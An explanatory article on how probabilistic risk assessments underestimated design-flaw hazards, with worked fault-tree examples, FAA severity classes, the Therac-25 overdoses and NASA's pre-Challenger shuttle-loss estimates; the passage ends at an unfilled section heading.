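# Probability estimates of design-flaw hazards that misled engineers and regulators

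## How engineers put probabilities on hazards

Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft, reactors and medical machines often estimate how likely their product is to cause an accident. Regulators use these estimates to decide whether a design may enter service, and sometimes whether it may stay in service. The usual method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), models the sequences of events that lead to harm and combines the probabilities of the failures behind them. The resulting estimates can be very small, and some have been badly wrong. Three well-known cases are the fault tree for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s; NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle, made before the loss of Challenger in 1986; and the hazard classification of flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner type that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. All three involved problems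 that lay at least partly in the design, where the standard calculation is least reliable.

### Random failures and design flaws

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a radiation beam at full power with no filter in its path. It is not yet an accident, since there may be nobody in front of the beam. Two quite different things can cause a hazard.

A random failure occurs when a part breaks down through wear, chance or noise. If 1,000 relays run for 1,000 hours each and ten of them stick, the maker can estimate a rate of about one failure per 100,000 hours. This works because the relays are similar and fail independently, so each one adds a little evidence about the others.

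A design flaw is a mistake in a specification, design or program. Every copy contains it and fails whenever the triggering conditions occur. Suppose the program in an altimeter mishandles heights below sea level. A thousand aircraft could fly with it for years between high airports without an error, and then each would fail on its first approach to an airport below sea level. Their clean records are not independent evidence that the program works, because they show only that the triggering conditions never arose. If one landing in 10,000 takes place at such an airport, the program fails on one landing in 10,000. But that rate depends on the airline's routes and can change when the airline adds a new one. Only someone who already knew of the flaw could calculate the rate, and it would be better to fix the program. Whether anyone can put a probability on a flaw that nobody has found is a harder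 question, and the answer depends partly on how little testing reveals about rare events.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, distinguishes between failures and errors. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for makers of large airliners, defines a "failure" as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An "error" is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause failures but does not count as one. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes, with more rigour where the possible effects are worse. So when a manufacturer calculates that a dangerous condition will arise once in a billion flight hours, the figure mostly covers parts that break and generally leaves out the chance that the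 design is wrong.

### A small fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a hazard or accident back to its possible causes. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst picks an undesired "top event", identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of each of those, and stops at "basic events" for which failure data exist. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate passes a fault upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

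Take a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full. If the switch fails, the pressure climbs until a relief valve opens, and if the valve fails as well, the tank bursts. The tank can also burst at normal pressure because a weld gives way. With invented probabilities for each fill, the tree looks like this:

- Tank bursts (OR gate)
  - Weld gives way: 1 in 100,000
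  - Pressure climbs with nothing to stop it (AND gate)
    - Switch fails to stop the pump: 1 in 100
    - Relief valve fails to open: 1 in 100

At the AND gate the analyst multiplies: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. At the OR gate the analyst adds, because either route is enough: 1/10,000 + 1/100,000 = 11/100,000, or about one burst in 9,000 fills. (Strictly, one should subtract the chance that both routes occur on the same fill. Here that is one in a billion, and analysts normally ignore it.)

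The tree also shows that money would do more good spent on the valve than on the weld, because the double failure contributes ten times as much as the weld. A full PRA links such trees along a sequence in which an event starts the trouble and each protective system then works or fails. Each step has a conditional probability, meaning its chance given what has already happened.

A fault tree does not show which causes of failure it omits. NASA warns analysts that a tree includes only the faults they judge realistic, not every possible cause. The handbook's ground rules deliberately leave out human "errors of commission", in which a person does something unforeseen, because an analyst would have to consider an almost unlimited range of actions. That reason is sensible, but it is unrelated to how often people make such errors.

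### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying at the AND gate was valid only if the switch and the valve fail independently. Suppose instead that both sit on the same narrow pipe, and that on 1 fill in 1,000 ice blocks the pipe and disables both. Suppose also that each device still fails 1 time in 100 overall, so ice causes a tenth of its failures.

The two devices now fail together about 1.08 times in 1,000, once because of ice and 0.08 times by coincidence (roughly 0.009 × 0.009). Counting weld failures as well, the tank bursts about once in 920 fills, ten times as often as before. The devices' separate service records would not show this increase, because each device still fails 1 time in 100.

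The general rule for two events A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the devices are independent, the valve's chance of failing is 1 in 100 whatever the switch does. With the ice, the valve's chance of failing rises to about 11 in 100 once the switch has failed. The same rule appears in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of one of the FAA's risk methods. The review committee observed that dependence usually raises the later probabilities in a chain, so analysts who neglect it tend to understate the risk and may reach an unsafe decision.

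This mistake grows with the number of safeguards. NASA gives the example of three redundant parts that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three parts fail together once in a billion. If just 1% of failures have a cause that takes out all three, the probability is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Even 1% may be too low. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at 10%. At that share, all three parts would fail together about once in 10,000. Adding a fourth or fifth identical part would hardly help, because redundancy cannot reduce the risk below the probability of the common cause.

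A design flaw is the clearest example of a dependent failure, and NASA lists a common design or material deficiency first among its examples of common causes. Keeping spares on the shelf does not solve the problem. Jones wrote in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* that a spare survives an external event that disables the running units, but a spare with the same design defect can fail later in the same way. Parts of different design from different makers give better protection, though they may still share an unnoticed weakness.

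### Severity classes in aviation

The acceptable probability of a failure depends on how severe its effects would be. Aviation regulators therefore assign each failure a severity class, which sets the highest probability allowed. In the FAA guidance, these limits are average probabilities per flight hour, given as orders of magnitude rather than exact thresholds.

| Severity class | Effect | Probability allowed per flight hour |
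|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
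| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure right at the major limit would occur 30 times a year, one at the hazardous limit about every three years, and one at the catastrophic limit about every 330 years.

The billion-hour figure began as a share of an allowed accident rate. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody had measured a failure rate that low.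 The FAA has kept the values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable, but it does not treat them as targets for the accident rate.

Under a separate design rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. A "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If the air tank were an aircraft system and its bursting would be catastrophic, the icy pipe would break this rule, and an estimate of one blockage in a billion hours would not ordinarily make the design acceptable. There are narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen.

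The current version of the regulation dates from August 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the criteria more uniform across aircraft systems and tightened the treatment of latent failures, which give no sign when they occur. Previously, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such pairs. The amendment also added the hazardous class to the American rule. Earlier FAA guidance had only implied a similar "severe major" class, while European regulators already used "hazardous".

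The FAA does not consider a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. Data on component failure rates are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. The calculation leaves out pilots' mistakes because the agency does not consider it feasible to quantify them. If the crew can recognise a failure and the required response does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will carry it out, in effect giving their response a probability of 1.

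### Four ways an estimate can mislead

One source of error in a fault tree is a wrong input. If the tank's pressure switch actually fails 1 time in 10, more often than the tree assumes, the tree's answer is roughly nine times too low even though its structure is right. More data on the switch would correct the error.

A missing cause is harder to catch. An analyst who never thought of ice would have had accurate figures for the switch, the valve and the weld, and combined them correctly, but still been wrong by a factor of ten. More data on those parts would have made the analyst more confident without correcting the error.

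A wrong severity class can do damage even when the probability is accurate. A failure that occurs once in a million flight hours is easily acceptable if it is classed as major, but if it is classed as catastrophic, it is a thousand times too frequent and the manufacturer has to redesign the system. The FAA also generally expects a detailed safety analysis for hazardous and catastrophic failures, while a design review and a good service history may be enough for a major one. Yet the classification is necessarily qualitative, as the FAA acknowledges, and it often depends on what the analyst expects the crew to do.

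Finally, people can misread or ignore a sound number. If one fill in 9,000 causes a burst, a factory with 50 tanks, each filled ten times a day, should expect a burst about every 18 days. A manager might think the risk sounds remote, or might understand the figure and carry on anyway. The analyst would not be at fault in either case.

An accident does not by itself show which of these went wrong, or whether any of them did, because even an event correctly given a probability of 1 in 100 will sometimes happen. To find a mistake, one has to know how the analysts arrived at the number and what others did with it.

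### What each kind of evidence can test

Case reports, such as accident inquiries, can recover the inputs to an estimate, its omissions, and the meetings in which somebody accepted the figure, but finding a general error rate requires records that compare many predictions with the failures that followed. Experiments can isolate how people make estimates, for example by hiding part of a fault tree and seeing whether they notice, though the participants seldom have an engineer's time or data. Mathematics can set limits on what any amount of failure-free operation proves, whoever makes the estimate.

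The three best-known failures are a poor guide to how often probability estimates go wrong, because investigators study the estimates that preceded disasters and hardly anyone writes up a fault tree whose hazard never materialised. Flying became much safer over the decades in which these methods spread through aviation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* gives a worldwide fatal accident rate for commercial airliners of about 4.2 per million flights in 1977 and less than 0.4 in 2017. That fall had many causes, so it does not show that the probability estimates were accurate.

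## The Therac-25 fault tree

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, brought to market in late 1982. Hospitals installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. In a March 1983 fault tree, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

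Most of what outsiders know about these accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Nancy Leveson is a software safety researcher, and Clark Turner was a lawyer studying for a doctorate in computer science. No authority officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson (1995) noted in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her textbook on system safety. She and Turner worked from letters, lawsuit depositions and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They learned little about how AECL had developed or managed the software, and none of the AECL employees questioned in one lawsuit could describe the programmer's education or experience.

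The journalist Barbara Wade Rose reported in *Fatal Dose* (1994) that AECL called the account inaccurate in places but declined to say where. She also noted that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. That is a reason for some caution about how the account portrays AECL's conduct, though much of the portrayal comes from the company's own letters. The main software faults are better supported, since AECL itself described the programming errors and corrected them.

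### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam, which it used directly to treat tumours near the surface. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment. The basic hazard was therefore a beam at the current needed for X-ray treatment with no filter in its path.

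A rotating turntable put the right equipment in front of the beam. One position held the target and filter for X-rays. Another held the magnets that spread the electron beam over a safe area. The third, the field-light position, held a mirror and was meant only for aiming. In that position, a lamp showed where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The computer read the turntable's position from three small switches.

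AECL had built an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. The Therac-20's computer made it more convenient to use, but the hardware could work safely without it. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks also guarded against unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software and left out some of the hardware that had performed them. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for the even older Therac-6, and AECL also reused some Therac-20 routines.

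The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not test the design before it went on sale. AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Charles Huff, a psychologist who prepared teaching materials on the case, called the claim of equivalence optimistic in *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), because AECL had moved most of the safety mechanisms into software.

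### What the 1983 figures covered

AECL's fault tree rested on three assumptions about the computer:

- Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis left out any that remained.
- Programs do not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
- When a computer makes an error in execution, the cause is a faulty component or a random disturbance, such as an alpha particle or electromagnetic noise.

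The second assumption is true, and the third would be reasonable for a program without mistakes. Together with the first, however, they excluded software design flaws from the fault tree, even though software now performed most of the safety functions.

AECL's fault tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but its report justified neither number. Leveson and Turner inferred from the assumptions that both figures covered only hardware failures. If so, 10⁻¹¹ might have been a fair estimate of how often a stray particle would change the energy setting. But a reader would take the label to include every way the computer could select the wrong energy.

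The testing behind the first assumption was also thin. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL later told the FDA that no single test plan or test report existed for the software.

Leveson and Turner give no unit for either probability. Rose reported that the machine in Marietta, Georgia, had given 20,000 treatments before its accident, when it had been running for about six months. At that pace, all eleven machines together would have given 440,000 treatments a year. If 10⁻¹¹ was a probability per treatment, the computer would have selected the wrong energy about once in 230,000 years. If it was a probability per hour, eleven machines running day and night would have had this error about once in a million years.

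### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads can kill if delivered to the whole body. The doses below are estimates because the machine's instruments did not record the overdoses, and clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | Cause |
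|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder | Never established |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Probably software |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic ulcer needing surgery; minor lasting disability | Never established |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months | Data-entry fault |
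| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Brain injury; died of the overdose after three weeks | Data-entry fault |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications from the overdose, while terminally ill with cancer | Counter overflow |

Rose wrote that the counter overflow also caused the Hamilton accident and the first one at Yakima, but nobody showed this by experiment. It may be true, since both Yakima patients had the same striped burn and an FDA official thought the fault had "probably occurred" at Hamilton. However, Leveson and Turner concluded that there was no way to tie the first three accidents to particular software errors.

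### The data-entry fault at Tyler

Both Tyler accidents happened to the same experienced operator, who typed quickly. Most of her patients had X-ray treatment, so she sometimes typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for "e", electrons. Correcting this took a few keystrokes. The danger lay in a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of routines that run side by side. Leveson and Turner reconstructed it from AECL's description:

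1. The operator types "x" and presses the return key through the remaining entries until the cursor reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program records that data entry is complete.
2. One routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set the magnets that bend the beam inside the machine, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The operator notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the eight seconds are over.
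4. The magnet routine was supposed to watch for such changes, but because of a programming error it stopped watching after the first of several short delays. The beam settings therefore stay at those for X-rays.
5. Meanwhile another routine reads the corrected entry and turns the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen shows an electron treatment and reports that the beam is ready. The program never checks whether the beam settings match the turntable, and the operator switches on the beam.

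The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, so they gave a very low reading. In the first accident, they showed 6 units delivered when the operator had asked for 202. She was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear that the patient was trying to get up.

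After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. The malfunction occurred only when the editing was fast enough, so reproducing it took many attempts, but with practice Hager could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager explained how fast the editing had to be. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine in another country. A random failure would not recur on different machines whenever someone typed the same thing at the same speed.

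The Therac-20 had the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, ran a Therac-20 used to teach students radiation therapy. When a new class arrived, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then not at all for months. Borger found that the students were editing the entries in unusual ways, which triggered the fault found at Tyler. The machine's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the problem had seemed only a nuisance.

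According to Huff's history, AECL's analysts assumed that the program had no design problems because the older machines had run it for years without detectable errors. But the software had repeatedly gone wrong on at least one of those machines, and the hardware interlocks that AECL later removed had hidden the consequences. The older machines' safety record therefore depended on the interlocks as well as the software, and couldn't show that the software was safe on its own.

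An average accident rate would have described the risk poorly, because the risk depended on who was typing, how fast they typed, and how often they had to correct the treatment mode. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, and the second followed three weeks later.

### The counter at Yakima

The accident of January 1987 had a simpler cause. Before a treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a stored number each time. A second routine checked that the turntable was in the right place, but the program skipped this check if the number was zero.

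The number was stored in a single byte, so it could not exceed 255, and the next addition returned it to zero. As a result, the software did not check the turntable on every 256th pass. At Yakima, the operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to aim the beam. Leveson and Turner explained that he gave the "set" command just as the number rolled over. The machine then fired its full 25-million-volt beam at the mirror, with neither the X-ray target nor the spreading magnets in place.

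The rollover came on the 256th pass in every copy of the program, and only when an operator gave the command varied. The overdose looked like chance to the staff because the same command had been harmless many times before, AECL's tests indicated that the machine was working perfectly, and investigators could not reproduce the overdose at first. AECL spent a week on the hardware before it looked for a cause in the software. It fixed the flaw by making the program store a fixed non-zero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

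If all eleven machines had worked at the Marietta pace for four full years, they would have given about 1.8 million treatments. That is an overestimate, since some of them started later. The two Tyler accidents and the second one at Yakima alone therefore amount to at least one software-caused overdose per 590,000 treatments. This rough rate is about 170,000 times AECL's 1983 figure for the wrong energy and more than 400 times its figure for the wrong mode, if AECL meant either as a probability per treatment. The difference is mostly due to what AECL left out of its analysis.

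### Hamilton and the "five orders of magnitude"

AECL made a second numerical claim after the Hamilton accident, and records document the effects of this one. On July 26, 1985, a 40-year-old woman came to the Hamilton clinic for her 24th treatment. The machine shut down after five seconds, and its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did, and the same thing kept happening until, after the fifth pause, the machine would not resume. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. When the woman returned three days later with burning pain and swelling in her hip, the clinic took the machine out of service.

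AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but its engineers suspected that one of the turntable's three switches had failed briefly. They wired in the errors they thought must have occurred and found that a single wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position. They also found that a locking plunger could extend while the turntable was far out of place. AECL redesigned the signals so that one faulty switch could no longer make the computer misread the turntable's position, and it changed the software to track the turntable as it moved.

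The company then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it wrote in its final report to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch had been inconclusive.

Leveson and Turner could only guess where the factor of 100,000 came from. A switch of this type typically has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, and AECL may have multiplied that by the other probabilities at an AND gate. Such a calculation could be correct for the switches and still be almost useless for estimating the risk of an overdose. Eliminating switch failures could have reduced the total risk by a factor of 100,000 only if they accounted for at least 99.999% of it, and AECL did not know whether a switch had ever failed.

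Others wanted a safeguard that would work whatever the cause. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the clinic's operator recommended that a device separate from the computer verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same thing in November, and also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction so that an operator could not continue by pressing a key. In January 1986, the clinic's lawyer reported continuing trouble with the turntable and repeated the request for an independent device. AECL did not fit one at that time, but it cut the number of retries allowed from five to three.

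### How the claim affected later reports

In September 1985, AECL installed the turntable changes on the Yakima machine, and in December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered whether the slotted trays that shape the beam had caused it, ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy, and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. In February 1986, AECL replied to the hospital's inquiry with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and added that apparently no other patients had had similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

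A year later, after the second Yakima accident, the hospital's physicist explained in a report why the staff had not suspected an overdose. He quoted the claim of five orders of magnitude, converted it to a 10,000,000 percent improvement in safety, and wrote that because of it they had not believed the accelerator could malfunction. The physicist David Judd gave Rose the same explanation: "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine."

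The number was one of several reasons for disbelief. In June 1985, before AECL made the claim, it told the physicist at Marietta that the beam could not have failed to spread properly. The Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. The hospitals also did not know about one another's injured patients, and knowing might have made them doubt any calculation. Still, the Yakima report is unusually direct evidence, because the people who dismissed the machine as a cause said that a risk estimate had persuaded them. Leveson and Turner quote nothing comparable about the 1983 figures. The better-known 10⁻¹¹ may have influenced AECL's own engineers, but the documents do not show it.

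After the March 1986 accident at Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly still said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, company staff also said that they knew of no other overexposures, although AECL had investigated the one at Hamilton. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital resumed treatment on April 7. Four days later, the machine fatally injured a second patient.

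In September 1986 AECL was still making such claims, telling the FDA that its planned corrections improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The second Yakima accident came less than four months later, before AECL had installed those corrections. An AECL manager said that they would have prevented it, so the accident does not refute this particular claim. But the accident convinced the FDA that correcting the known errors was not enough. In an internal memo of February 1987, a senior FDA official doubted that the agency could find every way the software might fail. That month American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25.

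### The analysis of 1988

The FDA made a new safety analysis a condition of approving AECL's repairs, and AECL issued the final report in November 1988. It again contained fault trees, but AECL now gave every software event a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. If eleven machines each ran for 2,000 hours a year, a given software event would occur about twice a year among them. If the 1983 figure was also hourly, the new rate was ten million times the old rate for selecting the wrong energy.

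The new rate was more cautious but still hard to defend. Leveson and Turner objected to using one rate for every kind of software error, which they compared to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. AECL acknowledged that many of its results depended on the rate it chose. It used the trees mainly to find combinations of failures that could cause harm and to compare their importance, and a rough rate matters less for those purposes.

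AECL also hired an outside consultant to read the code for the four functions that could cause the most serious hazards. The consultant found the code for beam shut-off and dose calibration straightforward and saw no way for it to go wrong. Leveson and Turner doubted that anyone could be so sure about a program in which several routines shared memory. The consultant also found no errors in the code for spreading the electron beam and selecting its energy. But that code was complex, inspection time was limited and a malfunction could do great harm, so AECL took little confidence from the inspection and decided to fit both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

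Five years earlier, AECL had assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy. The company now added hardware because it could not be confident in the software, and it did not need an accurate probability to make that decision.

At a meeting in March 1987, the physicists who used the machines insisted on an independent device that would measure each pulse of radiation and stop the beam if one was too strong. After AECL installed the new equipment at Yakima, Judd and an AECL representative tried to cause an overdose, with the beam aimed at plastic. They disconnected the other safety devices one at a time and reloaded the old software. According to Rose, the pulse monitor still shut the machine down. She found no report of another accident at the hospitals that kept their modified machines, though only a handful of machines were involved, over about seven years.

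Leveson (2017) returned to the case in *The Therac-25*, blaming the machine's risk assessments for "dangerous complacency" and arguing more broadly against assigning probabilities to specific software flaws. She wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. Because her sample includes only systems that had accidents, it can't show how often such assessments are wrong in general.

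As an alternative, she pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not accept predicted probabilities as evidence and relies on observations, measurements and tests that others can verify. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before it set up the programme in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. An organisation can therefore manage serious hazards without predicted probabilities, but the programme also made many other changes, so it is unclear how much leaving them out contributed to the improvement.

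## NASA's estimates of shuttle loss before Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people aboard. It was the 25th shuttle flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

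The NASA managers' figure for the shuttle seems not to have been based on any calculation, although NASA had tried to calculate the risks of its Moon missions twenty years earlier. AECL's estimate of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25 was at least part of a fault tree.

### Why NASA gave up calculating risks

At the start of the Apollo programme, NASA accepted that quantitative risk analysis could help it make decisions. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the results discouraged the agency. The analysts were unsure how often each subsystem would fail, so they used deliberately high figures instead of average ones. These overestimates compound when a mission depends on many subsystems. For example, if a mission depends on 20 subsystems that each fail 1 time in 200, its true chance of success is about 90%. If a cautious analyst puts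 each failure rate at 1 in 20, the calculated chance is 36%.

Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one Apollo analysis put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of so many landings would have been about one in ten million. Jones believes that fear of failure made Apollo's engineers more careful, so the low estimate may have contributed to the missions' success. NASA concluded that such calculations were too pessimistic.

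NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers record how each part could fail and how bad the result would be. The most serious failures went on a Critical Items List, which had 2,369 entries before the Challenger accident. Because such a list shows what a failure could do but not how likely it is, as the National Academies pointed out in a 1988 review, managers still had to decide which items to worry about.

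Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that within a few years of Apollo, people at NASA often cited failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per flight with little justification, sometimes for a subsystem and sometimes for a whole mission.

### What the 1 in 100,000 referred to

One use of the number was in planning the shuttle launches of Galileo and Ulysses, two spacecraft with plutonium power supplies. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights* that these launches required the president's approval. Someone therefore had to estimate how often a launch would go wrong.

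In a February 1985 document, NASA's Johnson Space Center set aside the failure record of unmanned rockets because, for a manned vehicle, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The centre also explained that manned programmes used "engineering judgment" where unmanned ones used numerical probabilities. Even so, Jones reports that the centre's own safety analysis put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

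NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, testified at a congressional hearing in March 1986 that NASA used engineering judgment to reach a "design objective" of one booster failure in 100,000 uses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. A design objective is a target, so turning it into an estimate requires finding out how close the designers came to meeting it.

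A manager gave the same number for the main engines. Feynman (1987) recalled in a lecture that he asked this manager and three engineers to write down the chance that the engines would fail on a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, while the manager wrote that it could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him for his confidence, he said "100 percent", then "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, citing a Boston Globe story, reported that NASA also estimated the chance of a breach of the casing around the plutonium at 1 in 100,000.

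These figures are inconsistent. If each of a shuttle's two boosters and three main engines failed once in 100,000 flights, and every failure were fatal, those five units alone would destroy one shuttle in 20,000 flights. A 1988 opinion piece, the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, considered 1,232 parts that could each end a mission. If each part failed once in 100,000 flights, about one flight in 80 would fail. A rate of 1 in 100,000 might therefore have been reasonable for a single part, but adding up the parts could not have produced the same rate for the whole shuttle.

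### Estimates from earlier rockets

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Senior NASA managers told him the shuttle was too safe to need them. He checked the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the boosters, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 24.

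Some of those were early flights of new designs, before engineers had found the mistakes. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the time. Each shuttle flight used two boosters, so the risk per flight would be twice as high. Ullian settled on a risk of about 1 in 100, which he considered high enough to justify the charges.

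The J. H. Wiggins Company, a consulting firm, had reached similar results before the accident. It studied the shuttle's launch hazards for NASA and found that the boosters posed the greatest risk. Jones, relying on a 1989 article by the journalists Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, gives the historical failure rate in the study as about 1 in 40. NASA then made an engineering judgment and "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

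In 1983, Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed this work in a report that Teledyne Energy Systems produced for the Air Force. They objected that the earlier study had presented the failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction", and that the lower estimates had "no quantitative justification at all". The Harvard Crimson reports their own estimate as one booster failure in every 35 shuttle launches, while Jones says they inferred "around one-in-a-hundred" from the boosters' track record. If Jones's figure is a rate per booster, the two estimates are closer, because each shuttle had two boosters and 1 in 35 per launch is about 1 in 70 per booster.

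The Crimson also reported that NASA's official estimate was about ten times lower than theirs. That is much closer to 1 in 1,000 per booster than to 1 in 100,000, so NASA apparently used more than one booster figure.

A federal board, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, assessed the plutonium launches for the White House. Its analysts used the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches to estimate a booster failure probability of 1 in 1,000. This was far lower than the failure rate in that record, but still a hundred times NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000. The panel's Pentagon member testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" any further.

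Silveira objected that the panel's calculation ignored advances in rocket design and the extra margins in rockets that carry people. The objection had some merit. Over the shuttle programme's 135 flights, which ended in 2011, one booster failed in 270 firings, a much better record than 1 in 50. Before NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, the rate was exactly 1 in 50, though a single failure is limited evidence. But a rate of 1 in 100,000 required the boosters to be 2,000 times as reliable as earlier rockets, and general progress in design is weak evidence for so large an improvement.

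### What 25 flights could show

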